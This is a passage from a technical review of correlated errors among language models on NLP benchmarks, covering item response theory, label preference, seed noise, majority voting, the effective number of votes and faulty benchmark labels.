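Items whose results rise and fall together across models aren't necessarily redundant. Item response theory usually assumes that a model's results on different items are independent once its ability is known. Pupils who do well on one arithmetic question tend to do well on the next, but examiners still set 40 because each answer is only a rough measure of ability. Vivek and colleagues have a stronger case for redundancy because they use confidence, which distinguishes a correct answer given a probability of 0.95 from one given 0.70,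 so fewer items may be enough.

The correlation between two items also depends on how much the models vary in ability. Suppose the logit of a model's confidence on an item is the model's ability plus a random deviation specific to that model and item, with a standard deviation of 1. In a group of models whose abilities have a standard deviation of 3, two items correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90. In a group of similar models, with a standard deviation of 0.5, they correlate at only 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.20. The items are almost interchangeable for telling a broken model from a working one, but not for choosing between two good ones. The 87 rows in the GLUE study are much more like the first group.

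A single ability per system also doesn't fully explain which questions it gets right. Rodriguez and colleagues fitted several versions of the model to 161 systems on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension benchmark with 11,873 questions in its development set. The simplest version predicted held-out results well, but richer versions predicted them better, including one that gives each system several abilities.

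They also allowed discrimination to be negative, where better systems do worse on the item, and treated this as a sign of a faulty answer key. The most extreme case was a question about why demand for rentals decreased, with the answer that demand for better housing had increased. The disputed SST-2 sentence also has negative discrimination among the prompted models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reported that many items with low discrimination are mislabelled.

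### A preference for one label

Items can move together because models differ in ability, but also because models favour particular labels. A weak model may lean towards one label regardless of the text, so its confidence in the reference label is high on every item with that label and low on the rest. The three invented models below ignore the text. For any film review, P gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, Q gives it 0.6 and R gives it 0.2. The cells show confidence in the reference label.

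| Model | Positive review 1 | Positive review 2 | Negative review 1 | Negative review 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 of 4 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 of 4 |
| R | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 of 4 |

Reviews correlate at 1 when they have the same label and at −1 when they have different labels. The table has rank 2, and one review of each label is enough to predict the other two. By the reasoning of Vivek and colleagues, half of these reviews are redundant, even though no model has understood any of them.

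Real prompted models can come close to this. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested ten models on 279 classification tasks and measured how unevenly each model's accuracy was spread over the labels. They divided the standard deviation of the model's accuracies on each label by its overall accuracy. The result is 0 when a model does equally well on every label, and 1 when it always gives the same answer on a balanced two-label task.

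With two worked examples or none, models without instruction training averaged about 0.9, and even instruction-tuned models averaged at least 0.6. With eight examples, the average fell to about 0.4. Larger models were less lopsided. The GPT-type models in the GLUE study were smaller than any that Reif and Schwartz tested and had no worked examples, so strong label preferences are very likely among them.

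How far label preference explains the GLUE correlations is a separate question. The argument here comes from analyzing the figures that Vivek and colleagues published, but they don't make this argument themselves.

Their accuracy table suggests that many of the fine-tuned models also gave every item the same label. On QNLI, 13 of the 27 score 50.5%, and on QQP eight score 63.9%. On RTE, five score 47.2% and three score 52.7%. Those two scores add up to 99.9%, as expected if five models always chose one label and three always chose the other. Fine-tuning had probably failed for these models, which makes the low rank of the BERT-type rows on QNLI less surprising.

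The evidence from SST-2 on whether items group by label is mixed. Vivek and colleagues choose a few items, called anchor points, to stand in for the many others they correlate with, and weight each anchor by the share of the dataset it represents. In one set of three SST-2 anchors, a positive sentence has a weight of 0.47, a negative one has 0.48, and a harder positive one has 0.05. The positive anchors therefore represent 52% of the dataset and the negative one 48%, close to the actual split between the labels, as one would expect if the items grouped by label. But the weights don't show which items each anchor represents, so the match could be a coincidence.

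Nearly all the correlations between sentences in the sample of 50 from SST-2 are positive. If differences in the models' label preferences alone caused these correlations, pairs of sentences with different labels would correlate negatively, and such pairs make up about half of all pairs in an evenly split sample. Differences in the models' ability must therefore play a large part.

A mixture of the two fits both observations. Let each model have an ability and a leaning towards "positive". On the logit scale, the leaning raises its confidence on positive items and lowers it by the same amount on negative ones. If ability and leaning are unrelated across models, with variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, and nothing else varies, items with the same label correlate at 1. Items with different labels correlate at

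$$r = \frac{\sigma_s^2 - \sigma_b^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_b^2}$$

If the leanings have half the standard deviation of the abilities, this is 0.6. Every correlation is then positive, but items still correlate more strongly with others of the same label, so a method that selects two representative items will choose one with each label.

Label preference alone would give a rank of 2 on two-label tasks and 3 on MNLI. The pooled ranks match this for SST-2, RTE and MNLI, but they are higher for QQP, QNLI and MRPC, so those tables must contain something besides label preference. The matches are weak evidence for label preference, because a single scale of ability can also produce a rank of 2 or 3 once the logits are converted to probabilities.

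A direct test would estimate each model's preference for each label, remove it and see what correlation is left. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. It extends the one-line model with a map that gives every model and item a position. The closer a model is to an item, the better it does on that item, given its ability and the item's difficulty.

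Items with the same correct answer were close together. Luo and colleagues measured how often an item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task shared its correct answer, on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for all ten. Yes/no items scored 0.96 and true/false items 0.89, but items with lettered options scored only 0.37. On a task about who is lying, the model BgGPT got all 122 items with the answer "yes" right and all 128 with the answer "no" wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse.

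When Luo and colleagues added a term for how well each model does on items with each correct answer within each task, the score for yes/no items fell from 0.96 to 0.11. The map still improved predictions of held-out results, so models share some structure beyond the labels. Most GLUE tasks have two labels, like the yes/no items where the effect was strongest. However, items with the answer "no" might also differ in content from those with the answer "yes", and the added term doesn't separate that difference from a model's tendency to favor one answer.

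Vivek and colleagues also found some evidence of shared knowledge, using another benchmark. They mapped 14 models' results on six subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. About 60% of a high school physics question's nearest neighbours on the map were also high school physics questions. A preference for option A or B wouldn't obviously produce this grouping by subject.

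### Noise between training runs

A response table doesn't show how much a model's results would change if the same model were trained again. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) measured this change for BERT in five sizes, from Mini to Large. For each size, they ran pretraining ten times with different random seeds, which set the model's starting values and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each result five times on MNLI, QQP and SST-2, which gave them 50 models of each size that differ only by chance.

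Two medium-sized (Base) models that differed only in the fine-tuning seed disagreed on about 8% of MNLI items, or roughly 785 of the 9,815 validation items, although their accuracies differed by 0.1 percentage points. Fine-tuning accounted for two to eight times as much of the item-level variance as the initial training.

This noise normally lowers the correlations between items, because an unlucky run misses scattered, unrelated items. But a run that fails altogether lowers confidence on all items, so one bad row can make many of them look more correlated.

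By averaging over runs, Zhong and colleagues also found that better models are not better on every item. Large was about ten percentage points more accurate than Mini on MNLI but did worse on at least 4% of the items, even after allowing for chance. Labelling errors explain part of this. In a blind check of the items that Mini nearly always got right and Large nearly always got wrong, the label was clearly correct for 66% on MNLI, 60% on QQP and 55% on SST-2, compared with 86% to 88% of other items. Zhong and colleagues found no common feature in the correctly labelled items that remained.

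Items also improve at different rates as models grow. Among MNLI items of similar difficulty for the Medium model, those that improved more from Mini to Medium tended to improve more from Medium to Large. But the correlations were only 0.03 to 0.33, and the results for QQP and SST-2 were also mostly positive and modest. A single scale of ability summarizes these tables fairly well, but it misses a good deal about individual items.

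### Newer models

Few studies have repeated this work on the same tasks with recent models, and the newer results mostly concern correctness. Two examples for inference are Kohli's panel of nine judges and de Paiva and colleagues' study of mathematical sentence pairs. In de Paiva's study, the first five models all gave the same label on 58.4% of the 279 pairs, and a more recent group of models did so on 68.1%. Agreement should rise somewhat as models become more accurate.

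In tests by de Paiva and colleagues, accuracy also depended on the label. Most of the ten models did very well on entailments and contradictions. Llama-3, at least, did worse on neutral pairs, getting only 48% of them right and calling 35% of them contradictions. If models differ mainly in how readily they answer "neutral", scores on neutral items will rise and fall together, whatever the items are about.

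Apart from the QQP and MRPC results above, which come from older models, the evidence on paraphrase is mostly isolated examples. *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), a benchmark for paraphrase detection, includes six pairs that a language model got wrong with every prompt. In some pairs, the only difference was that one text was active and the other passive, as in "X saddened Y" and "Y was saddened by X". Six hand-picked pairs can't show how often different models share such failures.

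## How many independent opinions a group of models provides

A majority vote is a simple way to combine the labels that several models give the same text. It works well if the models make different mistakes, because the others can outvote whichever one is wrong. If they make the same mistakes, nine models may be little better than two. A formula from survey statistics uses the correlation between the models' errors to estimate how many independent votes they are equivalent to.

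### The effective number of votes

Give each of $k$ models a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right. The average of these numbers on an item is the share of models that are wrong about it. Assume that each model's list of ones and zeros has variance $\sigma^2$, and that every pair of models has the same phi coefficient $\phi$, the correlation between two models' errors. The variance of the sum then consists of $k$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $\phi\sigma^2$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average:

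$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1+(k-1)\phi\right]$$

For $n$ independent models, the variance is $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent models whose average would vary as much:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

The statistician Leslie Kish popularised this formula for surveys that interview several people from the same neighbourhood, whose answers tend to be similar.

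| Models | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.3 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| no limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

As $k$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\phi$ and never exceeds it. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) states the same limit in terms of variance. For models with accuracy $p$, the variance of the average can't fall below $p(1-p)\phi$, however many models vote.

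### Voting with independent errors

The Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, describes the ideal case. Suppose each voter answers a yes-or-no question correctly with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the others. The majority is then right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine, and 98% with 25. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

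Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with language models in *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis*. They extended the theorem to more than two labels and applied it to Bloomberg headlines labelled positive, negative or indecisive for the markets. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two smaller BERT-type models, FinBERT and DistilRoBERTa, and fine-tuned all but GPT-4. The best single model had an F-score of 0.51, where random guessing scores 0.33 and a perfect classifier scores 1. A vote among the three fine-tuned models scored the same, and a vote among all the versions scored 0.01 higher.

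Lefort and colleagues concluded by elimination that the models were not independent, because they judged that the theorem's other conditions held. They didn't report how strongly the errors were correlated. Their labels came from an algorithm that tied each headline to the market's later moves. Headlines often give little clue to those moves, so models that all read them sensibly would often be wrong on the same ones.

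### Nine models on contested items

Kohli's study of nine models measured the correlation directly. It used ChaosNLI, a dataset from Nie, Zhou and Bansal's *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), which has 100 new human labels for each of 4,645 items. The items from MNLI and SNLI were all ones on which only three of the five original labels agreed. One describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and annotators judged whether it follows that she is listening to music. The original majority said it does, but 93 of the 100 new labels were "neutral". The new labels on another item split 50 to 50.

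The third part of ChaosNLI is the whole development set of αNLI, with no selection for disagreement. Each αNLI item has two observations and two hypotheses, and the task is to choose the hypothesis that better explains how the first observation led to the second. For example, if Jenny leaves a window slightly open and comes home to a mess, a burglar breaking in is a better explanation than her husband closing the window.

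Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each part, as described earlier for MNLI, and used the majority human label as the reference. The table shows the results for the nine models. The last row comes from a simulation in which each model keeps its own pattern of errors but votes independently of the others.

| | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean phi | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
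| Accuracy of the majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

On MNLI, the majority beat the best model, Qwen3-32B, by only 0.2 percentage points, a lead small enough to be chance. On the other two datasets, the majority was clearly worse than the best model. This comparison slightly favours the single model, because picking the best model requires the reference labels.

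Agreement among the models was also weaker evidence of a correct label than it would seem. All nine gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and that label was wrong on 9.1% of them. Kohli estimates that it would have been wrong on about 0.02% if the models' errors had been independent.

The 22-point gap between the majority's actual and predicted accuracy on MNLI probably overstates how much independence could improve accuracy. Nie and colleagues collected another 100 labels from a second group of people for each of 200 items from each part of ChaosNLI. On the MNLI items, the second group's majority matched the first group's only 86% of the time. The simulated panel, at 94%, predicts the majority label of 100 people better than another 100 people do. When the reference label is close to a coin toss, chance alone can make all the models "wrong" together.

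Models from different developers were only slightly less correlated than models from the same developer, with an average phi on MNLI of 0.39 compared with about 0.44. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). The least correlated pair was Gemini with Llama 4 Scout, at 0.16. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes was 1.93, below the average of 2.09 for all possible groups of seven. Kohli attributes this to the best models making their errors on the same hard items.

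*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) likewise found that models from different families had less correlated errors, but that mixing families barely reduced how often two models were wrong together. How often two models are wrong together also depends on each model's error rate, and a weaker model from another family can raise it by more than the lower correlation reduces it.

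Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers left the effective number on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike. Phi rose to 0.456, the effective number fell to 1.94 and the majority's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes made little difference either. Giving more accurate models more weight raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates the models' error patterns and the true labels together without using the reference labels, lowered MNLI accuracy to 70.7%. Its best result was on αNLI, where it closed about a tenth of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent models. A third method, which based the weights on the correlations between models, reached 72.4% on MNLI but lowered accuracy on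 αNLI by 2.5 points. Kohli found that removing a model often worked better. Six of the nine possible removals raised accuracy on MNLI, by up to 1.3 points.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, more than random guessing can explain. A random guess among three labels is wrong two thirds of the time, so even if the models had guessed independently on every item, they would all have been wrong on only about 26. The text or the prompt must therefore have led the models to a wrong label on at least some of the 51. The models wrongly labelled about half of the 51 as contradictions, although only 16.5% of the 1,000 reference labels were contradictions. Yet a sizeable minority of people often chose the panel's answer, which matched 35% of the human labels on average.

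Kohli also estimated the effective number of votes for people, and got 4.0 to 5.8 for groups of ten, about twice the figure for the models. Kohli simulated these groups by drawing ten labels at random from each item's 100, which treats the annotators as interchangeable. More than 1,700 people labelled the MNLI part, so the estimate is for ten strangers, and a small team trained on the same guidelines might have more errors in common. The comparison also favours people because the reference label is whatever most of them chose, so a mistake shared by most annotators counts as correct.

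### Correlation from shared difficulty alone

Shared difficulty alone can raise phi, as in the earlier example with 833 easy items, so two effective votes don't necessarily mean that the models classify text in similar ways. Shared difficulty can also make a vote fail. Suppose a benchmark has two possible labels for each item. On half the items, every model has a 5% chance of being wrong, and on the other half, a 55% chance. On any given item, the models' errors are independent.

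Each model is wrong 30% of the time overall, so the variance of its errors is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The covariance between two models' errors is the variance of the error rate across items, which is 0.25² = 0.0625 because each half's error rate is 25 points from the average. Phi is therefore 0.0625/0.21 = 0.30, and nine models provide 2.7 effective votes.

| Models | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority | Accuracy if all items were equally hard |
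|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 70.9% | 78.4% |
| 9 | 2.7 | 68.9% | 90.1% |
| 25 | 3.1 | 65.3% | 98.3% |
| no limit | 3.4 | 50.0% | 100.0% |

These results are much like Kohli's. The majority of nine is slightly less accurate than a single model and 21 points less accurate than independence predicts. On the easy half, the majority is almost always right, but so is each model. On the hard half, each model is right only 45% of the time, so by Condorcet's theorem voting lowers accuracy, and the majority is right 38% of the time. Adding models raises the effective number of votes but makes the majority less accurate, so the effective number is a poor guide to the majority's accuracy.

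Nine models like those in the example would all be right on about 315 of 1,000 items, close to the 290 in Kohli's data, but all wrong on only two or three, compared with Kohli's 51. To match the 51, the example would need some items that the models nearly always get wrong.

A similar pattern occurs in real data on a different task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 small models' estimates of unknown quantities. Once the average error on each question was subtracted, the remaining errors had almost no correlation (−0.01 to 0.03). But the average errors were similar from model to model, with correlations of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of outliers. Averaging more answers reduces the scatter but not the error the models share on a question.

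Kohli tried to account for difficulty, using human disagreement to measure it. The simulation of independent voting used separate error rates for items with low, medium and high disagreement. On MNLI, Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the gap in accuracy to difficulty. The figure rises to 13.5% with ten levels of disagreement instead of three, and across all the datasets 66% to 87% of the gap remains unexplained. In a second test, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items with similar disagreement, which should preserve any correlation due to difficulty and remove the rest. The mean phi fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

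This works only if the items people disagree about are also the ones models find hard. Suppose we use human disagreement to guess which half each item belongs to in the two-halves example, and the guess is right for 75% of items. The items we call easy then have an error rate of 17.5%, and those we call hard have 42.5%. Independent voting at these rates gives 83% accuracy, compared with 90% when we ignore difficulty, while the actual accuracy is 69%. We would conclude that difficulty explains about a third of the gap, although it actually explains the whole gap. If the guess were right for only 60% of items, we would attribute just 5% of the gap to difficulty, which is close to Kohli's figure for MNLI.

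Some evidence suggests that human disagreement is a weak guide to model disagreement. Across Kohli's MNLI items, the correlation between the two was only 0.30. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the models still provided just 2.67 effective votes. An item may be easy for people because they know what usually happens in such a situation, and hard for models because its wording is unusual. But Nie and colleagues found that the accuracy of BERT and similar models fell from about 90% on the items with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Unlike Kohli's models, though, these had been fine-tuned on human labels.

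The alternative is to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, did this with item response theory for 72 models on MMLU and 451 on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Once they allowed for each question's difficulty, most of the correlation between models disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

But this method can hide real similarity. If all the models in a study miss a question for the same reason, the method treats the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, which probably share training data and design, they found almost no correlation among them. The correlation appeared when they added other companies' models. They also proved that any pattern of right and wrong answers can be explained by models that are independent once we allow for enough properties of the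 questions. So we can't tell from the data how much of the correlation comes from difficulty unless we first decide what counts as difficulty.

I think Kohli's results show that human disagreement doesn't explain most of the correlation, but they leave open whether difficulty does. The cause doesn't matter to someone voting on similar items with similar models, because the vote will be less accurate than expected either way. But it matters for applying the result elsewhere. In the example, the same kind of models would provide nine effective votes on a benchmark whose items were all equally hard. The figure of two effective votes describes a group of models on a particular set of items, and ChaosNLI deliberately includes many contentious items.

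### Thirty-two models and three ways to count

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the measurement in September 2026 with 32 newer models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. It used 1,000 items from each of the same three datasets. The effective number of votes was about the same as Kohli found, even with more than three times as many models. The majority vote beat the best single model only on SNLI. All 32 models were wrong on 38 of the MNLI items, though Li and colleagues note that differences in item difficulty can also produce such clusters of shared errors.

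A right-or-wrong score ignores which wrong label a model chose and how many people would agree with it. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the share of models choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels, and the models split 80%, 20% and 0%. The squared differences add up to 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. If we instead estimated the human split from $m$ randomly chosen people, the expected squared error would be

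$$\frac{1-(0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2)}{m} = \frac{0.54}{m}$$

This equals 0.06 when $m$ is 9, so the models are equivalent to nine people on this item. Averaged over all items, the 32 models were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 people.

Their third measure asks how varied the models' departures from the human split are. It has the same form as the effective number of votes but uses the average squared correlation, then converts the result into an equivalent number of people. It gives the highest figures:

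| | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, from right and wrong | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| People needed to estimate the human split as well | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| People whose answers would be as varied | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

Part of the increase in the last row comes from the formula. Squaring a correlation between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so the same errors appear more independent. If every pair of 32 models had a correlation of 0.5, the ordinary formula would give 1.9 independent opinions and the squared version 3.7. When Li and colleagues applied the squared version to the same right-or-wrong errors on MNLI, the figure rose from 1.97 to 3.54.

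More variety also doesn't guarantee a better estimate of human opinion, because a model can add variety by being wrong in an unusual way. The second row is the relevant one for estimating how people would divide on an item. By extrapolation, an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.4 to 4.0 people, and the 32 models already reach at least 94% of that.

### When a vote beats its best member

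Correlated models can still be worth combining. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping products. The average phi was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so the 21 provided only about 2.6 effective votes. The panel still outperformed every member, which contradicts Lefort and colleagues' claim that a majority vote shouldn't beat the best model if the models aren't independent.

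Results on detecting emotions in text are more encouraging than those of the sentiment study. In *Confidence-Credibility Aware Weighted Ensembles of Small LLMs Outperform Large LLMs*, Elgabry and Hamdi (2025) fine-tuned five BERT-type models to sort English tweets into six emotions. They weighted each model's probabilities by its F-score on validation data. The combination had an F-score of 93.5% on the test data, compared with 93.2% for Qwen-1.8B, the best larger model they fine-tuned. They don't report the five models' separate scores or the correlation between their errors, so we can't tell how much combining the models helped.

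They do quote scores from an earlier study by Bárcena Ruiz and Gil Herrera, which used a similar method on the same dataset. Its five models scored between 89.5% and 92.9%, and voting raised the score to 93.7%. That is a worthwhile gain over the best model, but it falls far short of the more than 99% that five independent models, each with an accuracy of 91%, would reach by voting.

Groups of models that aren't carefully chosen seem to rarely outperform their best member. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every possible group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models on knowledge and question-answering benchmarks. The majority vote beat the best of the three in 9.95% of groups on MMLU-Pro, 4.68% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 0.61% on MuSiQue, where answers require combining several documents. When Kim chose the best model using half the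 items and compared it with the vote on the other half, the figures rose to 16%, 13% and 3%.

In every group, at least one of the weaker models was right on some item that the best model missed. But both of the others have to be right to correct the best model, and they were about three to four times as likely to outvote it when it was right as to correct it when it was wrong.

### Choosing the models

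If correlated errors limit a vote, it makes sense to look for models that are less alike. The difficulty is that many measures of diversity mostly reflect accuracy. One that Kim examined is the share of items that two models don't both get right. With average accuracy $\bar a$ and a share $w$ of items that both miss, it equals

$$2(1-\bar a) - w$$

For two models with 90% accuracy that both miss 6% of items, this measure is 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14. It rises when models share fewer errors, but also when they make more errors. In Kim's data, its rank correlation with the average error rate was between 0.97 and 0.99, so choosing the most "diverse" groups would largely mean choosing the least accurate models.

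The share of items that two models both miss is more directly relevant. For three models voting on right and wrong answers, the gain over the best member is exactly

$$1 - a_{\text{best}} - 3\bar w + 2f$$

where $a_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of the best model, $\bar w$ is the average share of items that a pair both misses, and $f$ is the share that all three miss. The vote fails whenever at least two models are wrong. Adding up the three pairs' shared errors counts an item missed by all three models three times, so the formula gives two of those back. Kim found that groups with fewer shared errors tended to gain more on MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA, even among groups of similar accuracy, though the formula makes some of this relationship unavoidable. On MuSiQue the relationship was too uncertain to confirm.

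*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) chose models by how much information each added to those already selected. On two question-answering benchmarks and on sentiment classification of IMDB film reviews, this did better than choosing the most accurate models, for the same number of model queries.

Li and colleagues checked every group of five and seven from their 32 models on the three ChaosNLI datasets, and from a partly different set of 32 models on online comments labelled for toxicity. For every dataset and group size, some groups were more accurate and more varied than the group of the most accurate models. Replacing at most two members of that group was enough to raise accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and the third measure in the table above by 25% to 56%.

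The swaps removed strong models that duplicated each other and brought in weaker ones. In the five-model group on SNLI, they replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-max, ranked first and fourth for accuracy, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, ranked 30th and last. The accuracy of the majority vote rose by 0.25 points. Whether models came from different developers was a weaker guide to which ones to combine. Groups of nine with at most one model per developer were about as varied as random groups on MNLI, and only about 2% more varied on the other two datasets.

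The gains in accuracy may not carry over to new items. Li and colleagues chose the groups and measured their accuracy on the same 1,000 items, where a gain of 0.1 to 1.1 points is one to 11 items. They compared thousands of groups to find each improvement, and some of those groups will have scored higher by luck.

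## Why models from different families make the same errors

Mixing models from different companies removed few of the shared errors in Kohli's panel, which suggests that shared engineering is not their main cause. Comparisons of hundreds of models support the same conclusion. The largest of these use exam questions, which models answer partly by recalling facts, and most of the questions have three or nine wrong options instead of one or two. The figures therefore don't carry over to sentence classification tasks such as MNLI or SST-2, although some of the causes may.

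### What predicts shared errors

Kim and colleagues used answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford University's HELM, to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They then used regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models adds to that agreement.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 14,042, with four options |
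| Average agreement when both err | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Agreement if errors were spread evenly | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Added by a shared developer | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Added by a shared base architecture | 0.076 | no data |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 0.050 | 0.136 |

On HELM, accuracy affects how often two models make the same errors far more than a shared developer does. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared architecture has a larger effect than one standard deviation of accuracy, but the effect of accuracy grows quickly as accuracy rises. When both models are two standard deviations above average, accuracy adds about 0.14 in the regression, nearly twice the effect of a shared architecture.

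Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with CAPA, their measure of agreement beyond chance. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Agreement was higher in the more accurate groups, both in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and in most BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

Growing confidence didn't seem to explain why similarity rose with accuracy. CAPA tends to rise as models become more certain of their answers, but the trend also appeared when Goel and colleagues ignored the probabilities, and when they used error consistency instead. Question difficulty didn't seem to explain it either, since similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions than on the rest.

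There is less evidence from tasks closer to sentence classification. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tested 15 open models on five datasets, including RTE and IMDB film reviews, all recast as true or false claims. It measured the errors of simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. On false claims, these errors correlated at 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families, so most of the correlation remains across families.

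Models that write alike also tend to make the same errors. Tieman and Markou collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similarly each pair of models wrote by compressing their answers together. The more sequences of text two answers share, the smaller the compressed file. After adjusting for length and character frequency, they compared this measure with the pairs' shared wrong answers on ten benchmarks. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, even among pairs of similar accuracy whose answers were equally close in meaning. The association was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. Faults in the benchmarks are unlikely to explain it, because the prompts were unrelated to them.

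### Wrong and disputable labels

A shared "error" may be a correct answer that the benchmark marks as wrong. Suppose two models each give the true answer on 97% of items in a two-label task, and their real errors are independent. If the reference label is wrong on 3% of items, the benchmark will mark both models wrong on nearly all of those items. The label errors alone would then produce a phi coefficient of 0.47 between the models' measured errors.

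The same faulty labels raise phi much less for weaker models, to only 0.06 if both models are 80% accurate. Label errors can therefore make models look more alike as they improve. They probably don't explain the trend Goel and colleagues found, because even strong models in that study made many real errors. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, got 51% on a filtered version of MMLU-Pro. At 50% accuracy on ten-option questions, wrong labels on 3% of items would produce a phi of about 0.02.

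In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) measured how many apparent errors were really label errors. They used four datasets for judging whether one text is consistent with another, a task close to inference. One, PAWS, consists of paraphrase pairs. They averaged the probabilities from GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B over four prompts. Two experts relabelled the items where the resulting label differed from the original, without seeing either label.

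| Dataset | Task | Models disagree with the label | Label is wrong | Share of disagreements where the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | paraphrase | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |
| VitaminC | fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| MNBM | summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |

With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. DeBERTa, a BERT-type model fine-tuned on the original labels, fell from 76% to 73%, perhaps because it had learned some of those labels' mistakes.

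However, the method favours the models used to choose which items to check. Labels were checked only when the combined models disagreed with them, so on a two-label task every correction changed the label to the models' answer. Corrections could therefore raise the combined models' accuracy but not lower it, and this may explain some of GPT-4's gain.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) finds bad labels by looking for items with negative discrimination, meaning items on which better models do worse. It traces the errors to mechanical labelling rules, mistakes copied from older datasets, and ambiguous items with no single defensible answer. The same pattern would appear if stronger models shared a real misconception, so someone still has to read the items to tell whether the labels or the models are wrong.

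Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* includes a law question for which none of 71 models chose the reference answer, D. The question concerns a state that requires new candidates to collect five times as many signatures as those who have run before. Five of the six models whose answers the lab displays chose B. The reference answer may be wrong, or the question may mislead all the models in the same way.

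*Beyond Accuracy: A Multidimensional Evaluation of Statistical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a manual check of exam questions that at most one model answered correctly. The answer key was wrong for two questions in a high-school exam. The others were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models couldn't see.

Grading can also be wrong when the label is correct. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates model errors from benchmark errors and grader errors, where a script rejects a correct answer because its form is unexpected. Several models that use the same unexpected form would appear to share an error.

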